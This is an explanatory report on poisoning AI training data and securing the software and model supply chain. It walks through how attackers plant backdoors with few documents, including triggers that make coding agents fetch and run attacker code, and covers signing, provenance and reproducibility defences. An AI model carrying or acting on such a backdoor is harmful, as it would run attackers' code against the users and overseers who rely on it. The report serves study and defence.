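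A snapshot of English Wikipedia starts on the 1st and 20th of each month and takes nearly a day. Several programs work through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady speed. An attacker can therefore predict when the next snapshot will reach a given article by adding the time the last one took to get there to the new start time. Carlini and colleagues could mostly predict this time to within about half an hour, and roughly a third of the edits that editors revert stay up longer than that.

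The researchers estimated that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia articles. The share was higher in 22 of the 35 other languages they examined, largely because smaller editions have more predictable snapshots, and reached 25.3 per cent in one. They calculated these figures without editing any articles. Wikipedia also blocks abusive accounts and limits how fast people can edit, so an attacker is unlikely to poison 6.5 per cent of it, but would need to poison far less.

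### The fixes and who adopted them

Dataset makers can guard against split-view poisoning with hashes. They compute a hash of each image when they add it to the list, and the download program discards any image that no longer matches. The makers of six of the datasets adopted this defence after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared still had no hashes.

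Checking hashes discards a lot of data, which may explain the reluctance. Of CC3M's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a user who insisted on a match would lose more than 60 per cent of the images still available. Most of the mismatched images had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures. Looser checks that tolerate small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker can design an image to pass such a check.

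The researchers proposed processing Wikipedia articles in random order when making a snapshot. Editors of the English Wikipedia took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so if the snapshot took 24 hours, about 90 per cent of articles would be safe from an edit made at a random time. Holding each snapshot back for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before release would work better, because the corrections could remove false edits that the snapshot had already captured.

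Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but there is no evidence that Wikimedia adopted either fix. In May 2025, *AI Data Security*, joint guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partners, still described Wikipedia's snapshots as open to this attack and recommended the same two changes.

### Comments on other people's websites

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, an open dataset for training language models. Most of the rest comes from general web crawls, and an attacker can't know which of those pages a developer will keep. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated an attacker's chances of getting text into the training data by posting automated comments on many websites.

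They took about 182,000 pages from a recent Common Crawl archive and found comments on 3.4 per cent of them. On private copies of those pages, they replaced the comments with their own text and ran the pages through Dolma 3's filters. The text extractor kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments. The filters for layout, language and quality together then let through 5.5 per cent of the pages that were left. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore:

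0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent

At that rate, getting 250 poisoned pages into the dataset takes about 190,000 attempts, which a spammer could easily make. Removing duplicate documents made no difference, because a comment is only a small part of a page and the rest of each page was different.

The true rate could be lower, because Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites and so could not measure how many comments a spam filter or moderator would have stopped. They also tested only one developer's filters. Their method can rule out routes too. They used it to show that automated advertisements almost never reach a training set, because the text that crawlers save doesn't include them.

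### How the 250-document experiment worked

Until 2025, researchers generally assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in what was then the largest poisoning experiment, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

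They trained language models from scratch in four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

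The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when each token in a text is hard to predict from the ones before it. If a model gives the actual tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

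perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

A model that gives every token in a text a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20. The researchers had each model continue 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity by more than 50, at which point the text was noticeably worse.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250. In the models trained on 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them.

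### Why a fixed number matters

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so for the largest model the share of poison was:

- 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens
- 13 billion × 20 = 260 billion tokens in total
- 420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 per cent

For the model with 600 million parameters, the same 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent. If success had depended on the percentage, the attack should have become much weaker as the models grew.

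Under the older assumption that an attacker must control 0.1 per cent of the training data, poisoning the largest model would have taken 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length. For a training set of ten trillion tokens, it would take about six million documents. Larger models would then be safer because they train on more data. But if the number of documents needed is fixed at 250, a larger training set helps the attacker by offering more websites to choose from.

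Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the extra clean text in their training data. Another likely reason is that ordinary text never contains the trigger, so the clean data doesn't teach the model to respond to it differently. The result also held for a backdoor that made an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German.

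Unlike in the attacks above, when an attacker wants to make a model worse in general, the damage depends on the percentage of the training data that is poisoned, so diluting the poison with clean text helps. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much poison raised a model's perplexity on clean text. The relative increase was roughly Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share of the training data and C and a depend on the model and how long it trains.

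Going from 260 billion tokens to ten trillion also means extrapolating by a factor of nearly 40. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern continues in larger models or holds for more complex behaviour, and earlier research found it harder to plant a backdoor that produces unsafe code than one that produces gibberish. The experiment stopped before post-training, so it did not show whether the backdoor would survive in a finished assistant.

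### From gibberish to harmful commands

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a far more dangerous behaviour and followed it through post-training. Their backdoor was meant to make an AI agent download a program from the attacker's server and run it. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 per cent of it poisoned. They then post-trained each one on only clean data to make it a command-line agent.

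One version of the trigger was a string of unusual punctuation marks. An attacker would have to plant this string somewhere the agent would read it. Another version was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths could occur naturally on the computers of Anthropic's staff, so an attacker could target the company without having to contact it.

Some of the poisoned documents imitated conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger. Others stated the rule as a fact in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update. With the file-path trigger, the prose version worked on 92.7 per cent of prompts in the largest agent after all its post-training, but the imitation conversations worked on only 3.2 per cent. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training easily overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way but leaves a false belief in place because nothing in the clean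 data corrects it.

To calculate these success rates, the researchers ran each prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if the agent issued the harmful command at least once. A rate of 92.7 per cent is therefore compatible with a success rate as low as 8 per cent on a single try, which is still alarming for an agent that thousands of people use every day.

The number of documents matters more for judging the threat. The 0.1 per cent share came to about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut that number to 2,500, using the punctuation trigger, success fell from 20 per cent of prompts to 1.4 per cent. They trained only one model at each of these lower rates and did not try the more effective file-path trigger at them. So a harmful backdoor can survive post-training in weak form with a few thousand documents, but nobody has shown that 250 are enough for a reliable one.

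Combining these results with the success rate for planted comments gives a rough idea of the work involved:

| Backdoor | Poisoned documents | Result | Comment attempts needed |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Gibberish, 13 billion parameters | 250 | Reliable, before post-training | About 190,000 |
| Harmful command, punctuation trigger, 4 billion parameters | 2,500 | 1.4% of prompts, after post-training | About 1.9 million |
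| Harmful command, file-path trigger, 4 billion parameters | About 500,000 | 92.7% of prompts, after post-training | About 385 million |

The last column is optimistic for the attacker. Graf and colleagues planted comments of about 38 words, much shorter than the documents in either experiment, and a quality filter would probably reject a page full of gibberish. But an attacker with their own website doesn't have to rely on comments. Anthropic points out that the hard part is getting a page included in the training data, since anyone who could guarantee one page's inclusion could make that page longer.

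Evidence conflicts on whether larger models are more vulnerable after post-training. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the file-path trigger worked more often in larger models, with success rising from 13.1 to 51.9 to 92.7 per cent as size increased. Graf and colleagues found the reverse when they taught models to prefer one company to another, such as Boeing to Airbus. Before post-training, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the chosen company 71.5 per cent of the time, compared with 52.5 per cent for a clean model. After post-training, the gap shrank from 19 percentage points to less than 3, and smaller models kept more of the effect.

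The difference probably arises because ordinary conversations give a model many chances to unlearn a general preference but rarely contain a backdoor's trigger. If so, post-training offers less protection against backdoors, which are the more dangerous attack. Both studies used models far smaller than the leading ones, so the trend at the scale of the leading models is unknown.

### Suppliers and annotators

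A supplier or annotator (a person paid to write or judge training examples) doesn't need to buy a domain or get past a web filter, because the developer has asked for the data. Post-training datasets are also much smaller than web crawls, and each example in them is meant to shape how the model behaves.

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on examples that taught it to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. This is the study's best evidence that the pattern extends beyond gibberish output, because the backdoor removed a real safeguard.

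One annotator writing 20 examples a day would produce 250 in two and a half working weeks, and could spread poisoned examples among honest ones over several months. Souly and colleagues note that attackers could infiltrate contractors, but that researchers have studied the practical side of this less than web poisoning. An outsider who breaks into a supplier, as criminals did at Mercor, might also be able to change its files.

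*Trained to betray*, a Microsoft report (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), warns that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code.

Later training by an honest developer only partly removes a backdoor. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor in agents by training them on 2,500 poisoned records of an agent at work and 2,500 clean ones. They then trained the agents on 5,000 clean records of solved programming tasks. In one setting, this cut the backdoor's success rate from 100 per cent to 40 per cent in the larger agent and 49 per cent in the smaller one. Clean reinforcement learning afterwards did not remove the backdoor, and in another setting it raised the success rate in the larger agent from 51 to 70 per cent.

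### Attempts outside the laboratory

The closest known case to real poisoning is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI to help publish millions of pieces of Russian propaganda. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) concludes that the network almost certainly aims to influence language models. Its audit found Pravda material in Common Crawl and signs that models had absorbed some of it.

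This is good evidence that a state-aligned group can get text into an archive that many developers use, but weaker evidence that the text affects finished models, because developers filter Common Crawl before training. Propaganda is also meant to change what a model says to everyone, so testers can check for it by asking the model about the war in Ukraine, whereas a backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears.

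Opponents of AI have tried poisoning as a form of protest. Futurism describes Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026 to trick AI companies' crawlers into collecting damaging data. Its effect on models is unknown, but Halder and colleagues' results suggest it will be small. Its goal is to make models worse in general, which would require a sizeable share of the training data.

AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports on a Reddit group with 46,000 followers, and on misinformation that once led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The error probably didn't come from poisoned training data, since a search summary can repeat a false claim from a retrieved web page without any change to the model.

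No attacker is yet publicly known to have planted a working backdoor in a leading model through its training data. An attacker who tried might wait a year for the next model and then find that its developer had filtered out the poisoned data.

### What filters and duplicate checks can catch

Filters work best against crude poison. The documents in the 250-document experiment were mostly random tokens, which a program can recognise by their high perplexity. Some developers also have another model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the effect of gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims.

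Well-written poisoned documents are much harder to find. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents read like normal technical notes, and the file-path trigger contained no unusual string to search for. They had a language model write the documents on 10,000 topics and in 50 styles, so a search for duplicates would find little, though it still catches an attacker who posts the same text everywhere. A better search would look for the same odd instruction across unrelated pages, but it would also flag many harmless pages.

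Filters would also have to catch nearly every poisoned document. If an attacker plants 5,000 documents and a filter removes 95 per cent of them, 250 remain. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) argues that poisoning can survive even defences applied to the training data. Souly and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a model learned a response to a secret prompt that never appeared in its training data, so even a perfect search for the prompt would have found nothing.

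### The official guidance

Six security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain wrote the 2025 guidance. CISA announced it on 22 May in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), which recommends it to defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The guidance is therefore aimed mainly at organisations that use AI, but much of it also applies to companies that train models.

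Its best advice is for organisations to log where each piece of data came from and what happened to it afterwards, in a signed database that allows additions but no silent changes. They should also hash the data, and whoever revises a dataset should sign the revision. Like hashing a supplier's batches, these measures expose later tampering but not a dishonest annotator. If one is found, though, the signatures would show which other examples came from the same person.

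The guidance also recommends asking suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material. This is worth having in a contract, but it gives little protection because a supplier may not know the data is poisoned, or may lie about it. It would be more useful to have a second person check a random sample of each annotator's work, and to limit how many examples any one person can contribute.

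The agencies suggest adding clean data to "outnumber" a small amount of poison, so that the model forgets it. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that clean data mixed in with the poison made almost no difference to a backdoor. Training on clean data after the poison did weaken their German-switching backdoor, but slowly and unevenly. The advice therefore looks doubtful for backdoors, though it remains reasonable against general damage to quality, which depends on the poisoned share of the data.

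The agencies acknowledge in their guidance that web crawls have no original version to compare pages with. They suggest trusting a claim or a caption only if many different websites carry it. This would make a single expired domain useless to an attacker, but it would also discard knowledge that few websites carry, and the Pravda network shows that one group can run many websites. The agencies advise organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it. A company fine-tuning a small model can follow that advice, but a leading laboratory can't realistically give up the web.

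### Testing the model and removing the poison

Natanzi and Tang recommend canary tests and private evaluations alongside checks on the data. In a canary test, a developer plants harmless examples in its own training data to see whether they affect the model. For instance, it could add 250 well-written documents claiming that a made-up word calls for an answer about penguins. If the documents pass the filters and the finished model responds to the word by talking about penguins, a real attacker could probably have succeeded the same way. The test measures how well the defences work, but it can't show whether somebody else has already planted a backdoor.

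Ordinary evaluations don't show this either. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents did as well as clean ones on standard tests and almost never issued the harmful command without the trigger. Private tests are still worthwhile for poison that works without a trigger, such as propaganda or a preference for one company, because an attacker can't prepare the model for unpublished questions.

Finding one poisoned document helps the developer a great deal, because it usually reveals the trigger, and testers can then check whether the model responds to it. With good source records, the developer can also find other documents from the same website or annotator. Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the poison first, and the defender can inspect both the data and the model afterwards. That seems right for a developer that keeps its training data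 and good records, but a company that downloads only the finished weights can inspect just the model.

The surest repair is to retrain the model without the suspect data. This is affordable for a fine-tuned model if the developer has stored each supplier's data separately and kept a checkpoint from before each stage of training. The persistence experiments suggest that training a model out of the bad behaviour often only weakens a backdoor, though many developers would be tempted to try this instead if the poison went in during pretraining.

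Since no check on the data is reliable enough, Hu and colleagues recommend also controlling what the agent can do. A list of approved network addresses, which stopped JFrog's secret-stealing model, would also have kept their agent from downloading the attacker's program. It wouldn't stop a backdoor that makes the agent write subtly flawed code, because that looks like the agent's normal work. Hu and colleagues did not test whether poisoned web text can plant such a backdoor, and they list it as an open question.

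## Provenance checks, signing and reproducible builds

Filters and tests cannot reliably show that a finished model is free of backdoors, so developers also check who made its files and how. Most of these checks come from ordinary software development. They are useful, but people often overestimate what they prove, because a valid signature does not show that a file is safe.

### One package from source to installation

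A laboratory loads its training data with dataset-reader, a hypothetical package whose source code is on GitHub. The maintainer wants to release version 3.1 on a registry such as PyPI or npm.

With trusted publishing, the maintainer tells the registry once which repository and workflow may publish the package. Each time that workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token. The registry checks the token against the maintainer's settings and returns a publishing credential that expires within minutes, so the project has no permanent token that an attacker could steal.

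According to npm's current documentation, permanent tokens and manual releases keep working alongside trusted publishing, and the maintainer has to turn tokens off separately. This is why npm accepted Axios 1.14.1 straight from the maintainer's account. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with oidc is generally available* (2025) was too optimistic in stating that npm would accept releases only from the authorised workflow once trusted publishing was set up.

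Next, the workflow builds the package and the build service records what it did. The usual format for this record comes from in-toto, which began as research at New York University. In in-toto's original form, a project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps of a release and who may carry out each one. Whoever performs a step then signs a record listing the hashes of its input and output files. If the file that leaves testing has a different hash from the file that enters packaging, somebody has swapped it in between. For dataset-reader, a single in-toto statement links the hash of the finished package to the repository, the exact commit and the workflow.

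The SLSA standard grades how hard it would be to fake this record:

- Level 1: a record exists, but nothing stops somebody from making it up.
- Level 2: a hosted build service creates and signs the record, so later changes to it show.
- Level 3: the service also isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing secrets away from the steps that the project controls.

Level 3 explicitly forbids one build from planting files in a cache that another build uses. The malicious TanStack releases carried Level 3 attestations even though the attacker had done this. The level therefore describes what a build platform is supposed to guarantee, and nobody retests that guarantee for each release.

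Signing used to require a private key that the maintainer had to guard for years. Sigstore, which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) backs, removes the need for one:

1. The workflow creates a new pair of keys and presents its identity token to Sigstore.
2. Sigstore returns a certificate that ties the public key to that workflow and expires after ten minutes.
3. The workflow signs the in-toto statement and throws the private key away.
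4. The signature and certificate go into a public log, where anyone can see new entries and nobody can quietly change old ones.

The certificate has usually expired long before anyone installs the package. This doesn't matter, because the log shows that the signature was made during the ten minutes when the certificate was valid. The maintainer can also monitor the log for signatures in the project's name that the project did not make, although somebody has to set up alerts and respond to them.

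If configured to do so, the laboratory's installer can now check the signature, the log entry and whether the statement names the expected repository. The laboratory then pins version 3.1 by writing its hash into a lock file. After that, the installer rejects any file with a different hash, even if its signature is valid.

| Check | What a pass proves | Attack it would have stopped | Attack it would have missed |
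|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning to a hash | The file is identical to the one the user chose earlier | Trivy's altered tags | Malware already in the chosen version |
| Trusted publishing | The registry gave permission to the named workflow | LiteLLM in March | LiteLLM in October |
| Sigstore signature | The signer held the named identity at the logged time | Mistral's PyPI upload from outside the pipeline | TanStack |
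| in-toto record at SLSA Level 2 or 3 | The build service linked this exact file to this source and workflow | Ultralytics 8.3.45 | Ultralytics 8.3.41 |

### A valid record of an unauthorised build

The Ultralytics and TanStack attacks showed that provenance records where a file was built, not whether intruders had access to the builder. Attackers still exploit this. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* that in September 2026 the security company CloudSEK linked the GHAPPIER campaign to another npm package with valid provenance.

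Malicious code running in a job can steal and use the job's short-lived token, as the TanStack worm did when it read one from memory and published with it. npm's documentation also describes these tokens as impossible to extract or reuse, which is wrong in such cases. Their short life does help against a thief who finds a token the next day.

Maintainers can narrow the permission further. *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* recommends naming a GitHub environment, which is a set of rules for a job, in an optional field that many projects leave blank. If the maintainer tells npm to accept only jobs from an environment called `release`, and tells GitHub that only the main branch may use it, an attacker who starts the workflow from a temporary branch gets no permission to publish. The setting would not have protected TanStack, because its hijacked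 release ran on the main branch, and anyone with an owner's rights can remove the setting.

With staged publishing, which npm introduced in May 2026, a pipeline uploads a release, but npm hides it until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. A worm that has stolen only a pipeline's token can therefore queue malicious versions but not release them. InfoQ (2026) reported in August that the strongest protections, staged and trusted publishing, remained optional and that projects had adopted them unevenly. npm has since changed the default, so a trusted publisher set up after 3 September can stage releases automatically but can publish them directly only if the maintainer allows it.

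The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, doubts that pipelines are the safest way to publish. For important libraries with few maintainers, it recommends publishing from a maintainer's own computer with strong two-factor authentication, because a pipeline has more hidden parts that can go wrong. The TanStack attack supports this view, but the Axios attack counts against it because the Axios maintainer's computer had a trojan on it. Staged publishing looks like the better compromise, because an attacker needs to control both the pipeline and a maintainer's session. It still depends on the maintainer noticing anything odd about a release before approving it.

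### The npm flaw reported in October 2026

Trusted publishing could give permission to the wrong person. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) describes a flaw that Bloom Security found in how npm recognised a repository.

Suppose a maintainer authorizes the repository `mira-labs/reader` to publish a package on npm, and later renames the `mira-labs` account. A stranger registers the old name, creates a repository called `reader` and adds a workflow file with the right name. GitHub's token for this workflow contained permanent identification numbers that would have revealed the change of owner, but npm compared only the names. The stranger could then publish a new version of the package without stealing anything, and that version would carry valid provenance under the maintainer's old repository name.

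According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), the attack worked only if the project had never published the package from that repository. An abandoned or half-finished setup was therefore more dangerous than one in regular use.

GitHub, which owns npm, confirmed the flaw within three days of Bloom's report and later changed the system. The scale is harder to judge because the count of more than 1,500 exposed packages is Bloom's own. Together the packages had just over a million downloads a month, or several hundred each on average, so few were widely used. Bloom carried out the full attack only on packages and repositories it controlled, and its researcher Golan Myers said nobody knew whether attackers had exploited the flaw.

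Bloom also warned of a worm that could spread through AI agents as they install packages. This is plausible, but no such worm has used the flaw. Adebayo reports that Bloom blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages. An attacker could have taken over that package, but that does not mean it contained malware.

GitHub had already dealt with the same weakness elsewhere. In April 2026, GitHub (2026) warned that the new owner of a recycled repository name might get into a previous owner's cloud accounts. It began adding permanent numbers to the identity that cloud services check. Bloom reported the npm flaw on 6 June, and GitHub announced a fix on 2 October, 118 days later. Bloom says GitHub did not answer six messages it sent in between.

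An unused trusted-publishing setup now expires after 48 hours. The first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity, so later name changes no longer matter. Maintainers should still delete setups they don't need before they rename or give up an account.

### Two builders and one package

A reproducible build removes the need to trust any single builder. Suppose the project's pipeline and an independent volunteer both build dataset-reader 3.1 from the same commit, with the same versions of every tool. They then compare hashes (shortened and invented here):

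| Situation | Project's pipeline | Independent builder |
|---|---|---|
| Clean source, both builders clean | `7d3e` | `7d3e` |
| Clean source, intruder in the pipeline | `91b0` | `7d3e` |
| Malicious source, both builders clean | `c25f` | `c25f` |

The mismatch in the second row reveals the intrusion even though the pipeline's file has a valid signature and attestation. To make the hashes match, an attacker would have to break into both builders and make the same change in each. The method misses the attack in the third row. If someone has slipped malicious code into the source, as PolinRider does with its altered commits, both builders will include it.

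This comparison would have exposed Ultralytics 8.3.41 if the second builder had started with an empty cache. If both builders had used the project's poisoned cache, they would have produced the same infected file. The comparison would also have exposed LiteLLM 1.107.0, because the attacker's pipeline built from a lookalike repository and an independent builder would have used the real one.

Two builds of the same source code often differ even when nobody has tampered with either. A file may contain the build time, or the two computers may list their files in a different order. Projects fix such differences one at a time, for instance by replacing the current time with the date of the last source change. Debian, a Linux distribution, has worked on this for more than a decade and can now rebuild most of its packages identically. Until a project has done this work, an investigator can learn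 very little from a mismatch.

### Why a second training run gives different weights

Training has the same difficulty in a much worse form. The rounding errors that make each run differ are especially large because training uses number formats that round heavily. One of the most common is bfloat16, which stores each number in 16 bits. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 therefore gives 256 again:

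(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 258

Chips usually keep running totals in a more precise format, which reduces these rounding errors but doesn't eliminate them. Processor cores finish in varying order, and the software groups the sums differently depending on the number of machines. Some libraries add more variation by timing several versions of a calculation at the start and choosing the fastest, which can change between runs.

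Random numbers also make training runs differ, but they are easier to control than rounding. They set the model's starting weights and the order of the training data. A program generates them from a starting number called the seed, so two runs with the same seed get the same random numbers. Using the same seed doesn't prevent rounding differences, however. Cesarano and Monperrus add that even a new graphics driver can change the arithmetic, so an exact repeat also requires the same software, including the driver.

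### The cost of an exact repeat

Some PyTorch calculations can give different results from run to run. PyTorch has a setting that replaces them with versions that always add in the same order. Its documentation warns that these versions are often slower, and that even with them PyTorch does not guarantee identical results across hardware or releases.

The slowdown from making runs exactly repeatable varies widely. In 2021, Zhuang and colleagues found that training image models took more than seven times as long in the worst case, on an older chip. Better software has since reduced the slowdown for some tasks. When the company Thinking Machines Lab made a language model's answers repeat exactly in 2025, the time for its test batch rose from 26 to 42 seconds. That experiment measured text generation rather than training, but it suggests that exact repetition need not cause a severe slowdown.

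Even a 20 per cent slowdown matters to a leading laboratory, because a 60-day run would take 72 days on a cluster that the laboratory could have used for something else. An outside checker would then need a similar cluster for another 72 days to repeat the run. The same precautions are easy to accommodate in a small fine-tuning job that takes an afternoon.

### Checking a training run without trusting the trainer

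Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check a run without repeating all of it. *Verde*, published in 2025 by a team at the computing company Gensyn, applies the two-builder idea to training. Two parties carry out the same run and save hashes as they go. If their final models differ, a referee compares the hashes at the halfway point, then keeps halving the remaining stretch. For a run of a million steps, about 20 comparisons are enough to find the first step where the parties disagree. The referee then narrows the dispute to a single calculation and repeats only that.

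This requires honest parties to get identical results on different chips, so the team also wrote a library that fixes the order of additions. Refereeing takes very little computation, but the method still needs two complete runs, and at least one of the two parties has to be honest.

Repeating randomly chosen segments of a training run takes less computation than repeating all of it. Suppose a laboratory divides a run into 1,000 segments and an auditor repeats 50 of them. If an intruder interfered with 100 segments, the chance of missing them all is roughly 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a per cent. If the intruder interfered with only one, the auditor has a 5 per cent chance of finding it. Sampling is therefore much better at catching sustained tampering than a single brief change. The laboratory would also have to store 1,000 checkpoints, each of which may be very large.

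Cesarano and Monperrus favour handling the stages of the pipeline separately. Some stages, such as data cleaning and converting a finished model to another file format, can give identical results every time, so a second party can check them by hash, as with ordinary software. Only the training step then needs special treatment, which leaves an attacker fewer places to tamper undetected.

Cesarano and Monperrus discuss two options for that remaining step. An auditor could repeat training many times and check whether the suspect model falls within the normal range of results. This seems weak against backdoors, since a backdoored model behaves normally on almost every input. The other option is a processor with a protected area that signs a record of the software it ran. They call both options promising but not yet available at the scale of the largest training runs.

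Another option is a mathematical proof of training, which takes a fraction of a second to verify but far too long to produce. In a 2024 system called *Kaizen*, proving one training step took about 15 minutes for a network with ten million parameters, which is thousands of times smaller than a leading language model.

**All these methods check that a developer followed a stated procedure on stated data.** They could expose an intruder who swapped a checkpoint during a training run. They would pass a model trained on 250 poisoned documents, because those documents would be in the recorded data and in every faithful rerun of the training.

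### Signed models

A signature on a finished model can show who released it and whether anyone has changed it since, although the model's hash can't show how it was trained. OpenSSF released the first stable version of its model-signing tool in April 2025, with help from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, and a standard format followed in June.

A language model is usually a folder of files, with the weights split into several parts. The signing tool hashes every file in the folder and signs the list of hashes, using either Sigstore or a company's own key. A user with the signed list can detect a change to any file, including the chat template, which a signature on the weights alone would not cover.

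Signing would have exposed the swap in the `DentalAI/toothfAIry` example, because a stranger who takes over an abandoned account does not get the original owner's signing identity. It would not have stopped the owner of the Hugging Face account Mir2k, who poisoned their own templates and could have signed the new ones. Users also have to know whose signature to expect, because a stranger could publish a fake Qwen2 model with their own valid signature.

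Schorlemmer and colleagues compared signing on four public registries in a study published in 2024. Nearly everything on Maven Central, the main registry for Java, had a signature, because Maven requires one. Hugging Face makes signing optional, and hardly any models there were signed. The researchers collected their data before OpenSSF's tool appeared, so the share of signed models may have risen since, but the contrast with Maven suggests that a good tool alone won't make signing common.

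### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials lists everything that went into a product, so a company can quickly check whether it uses a compromised package. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now also have fields for models and datasets. An entry can give a dataset's source, its hash and the models that depend on it.

With such records, a company that learned of a poisoned dataset could search for every model it had trained on that data. Someone has to write the records during training. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody can reconstruct the history of a training run afterwards, whereas a developer can regenerate lost build logs for ordinary software by building it again.

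AI systems are also harder to describe than a list of packages, because one model can derive from several others. A developer may train a small model on a larger model's answers, or average the weights of several models into one. Some components also work only with a specific version of another. A LoRA adapter, for example, needs the exact version of the base model it was trained on, but current formats don't enforce this. Cesarano and Monperrus propose a lock file for whole AI systems that would pin the model, adapter, prompts and data together.

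A company that rents a model over the internet can't make such a lock file work without the provider's help, because it never holds the weights. The provider can replace the model without changing its name. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent in three months, and customers had no way to return to the earlier version.

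Bills of materials are most useful after an attack is discovered. They depend on honest suppliers, and a buyer who sees "Common Crawl" listed can't tell from that entry what is on the billions of pages in the dataset.

### Checks that companies describe in their own systems

NVIDIA reports that since March 2025 it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, using the OpenSSF format. This lets customers check that a download matches what NVIDIA released.

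Google protects its data centres with Binary Authorization for Borg. Before a program starts, the system can check that a second person reviewed its source code and that a trusted build service built it from that code. Google says teams can also set it to record violations without blocking them. It would make an attack like the one on LiteLLM in October harder, because one person's stolen access would not be enough to put an unreviewed program into service.

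Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers handle AI requests too large for its phones. Apple publishes a fingerprint of each version of the server software in a public log. A phone encrypts its request only for servers that can prove, through a secure chip, that they run a logged version. An intruder at Apple could still publish a malicious version, but not secretly.

Anthropic's 2025 description of its stronger safeguards includes a control on which programs may run on employees' computers. This and the other companies' accounts are self-reported. They cover software and finished files, but give outsiders no way to verify how a leading model was trained.

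### Waiting before installing a new release

A waiting period, or cooldown, gives other people time to find malware before an organization installs a new release. Unlike the earlier checks, it requires no knowledge of what a good file looks like. OpenAI was phasing one in when the TanStack worm struck.

Most major installers now have this option, so there is less reason than before to go without it. Nesbitt (2026), in *package managers need to cool down*, counts five JavaScript tools that added it within six months, and the three main Python installers also have it. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, has waited three days by default since July 2026.

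The best-documented malicious package releases of 2026 did not last long:

| Malicious release | Available for | Would a one-day wait have kept it out? |
|---|---:|---|
| Cline 2.3.0, February | About 8 hours | Yes |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7, March | About 2½ hours | Yes |
| Axios 1.14.1, March | About 3 hours | Yes |
| TanStack packages, May | Exposed in about 30 minutes, removed later | Very probably |
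| Mistral's npm and PyPI packages, May | 2 to 4 hours | Yes |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI, October | 1 hour 44 minutes | Yes |
| LiteLLM Docker images, October | 2 hours 34 minutes | Only with a separate rule for Docker images |

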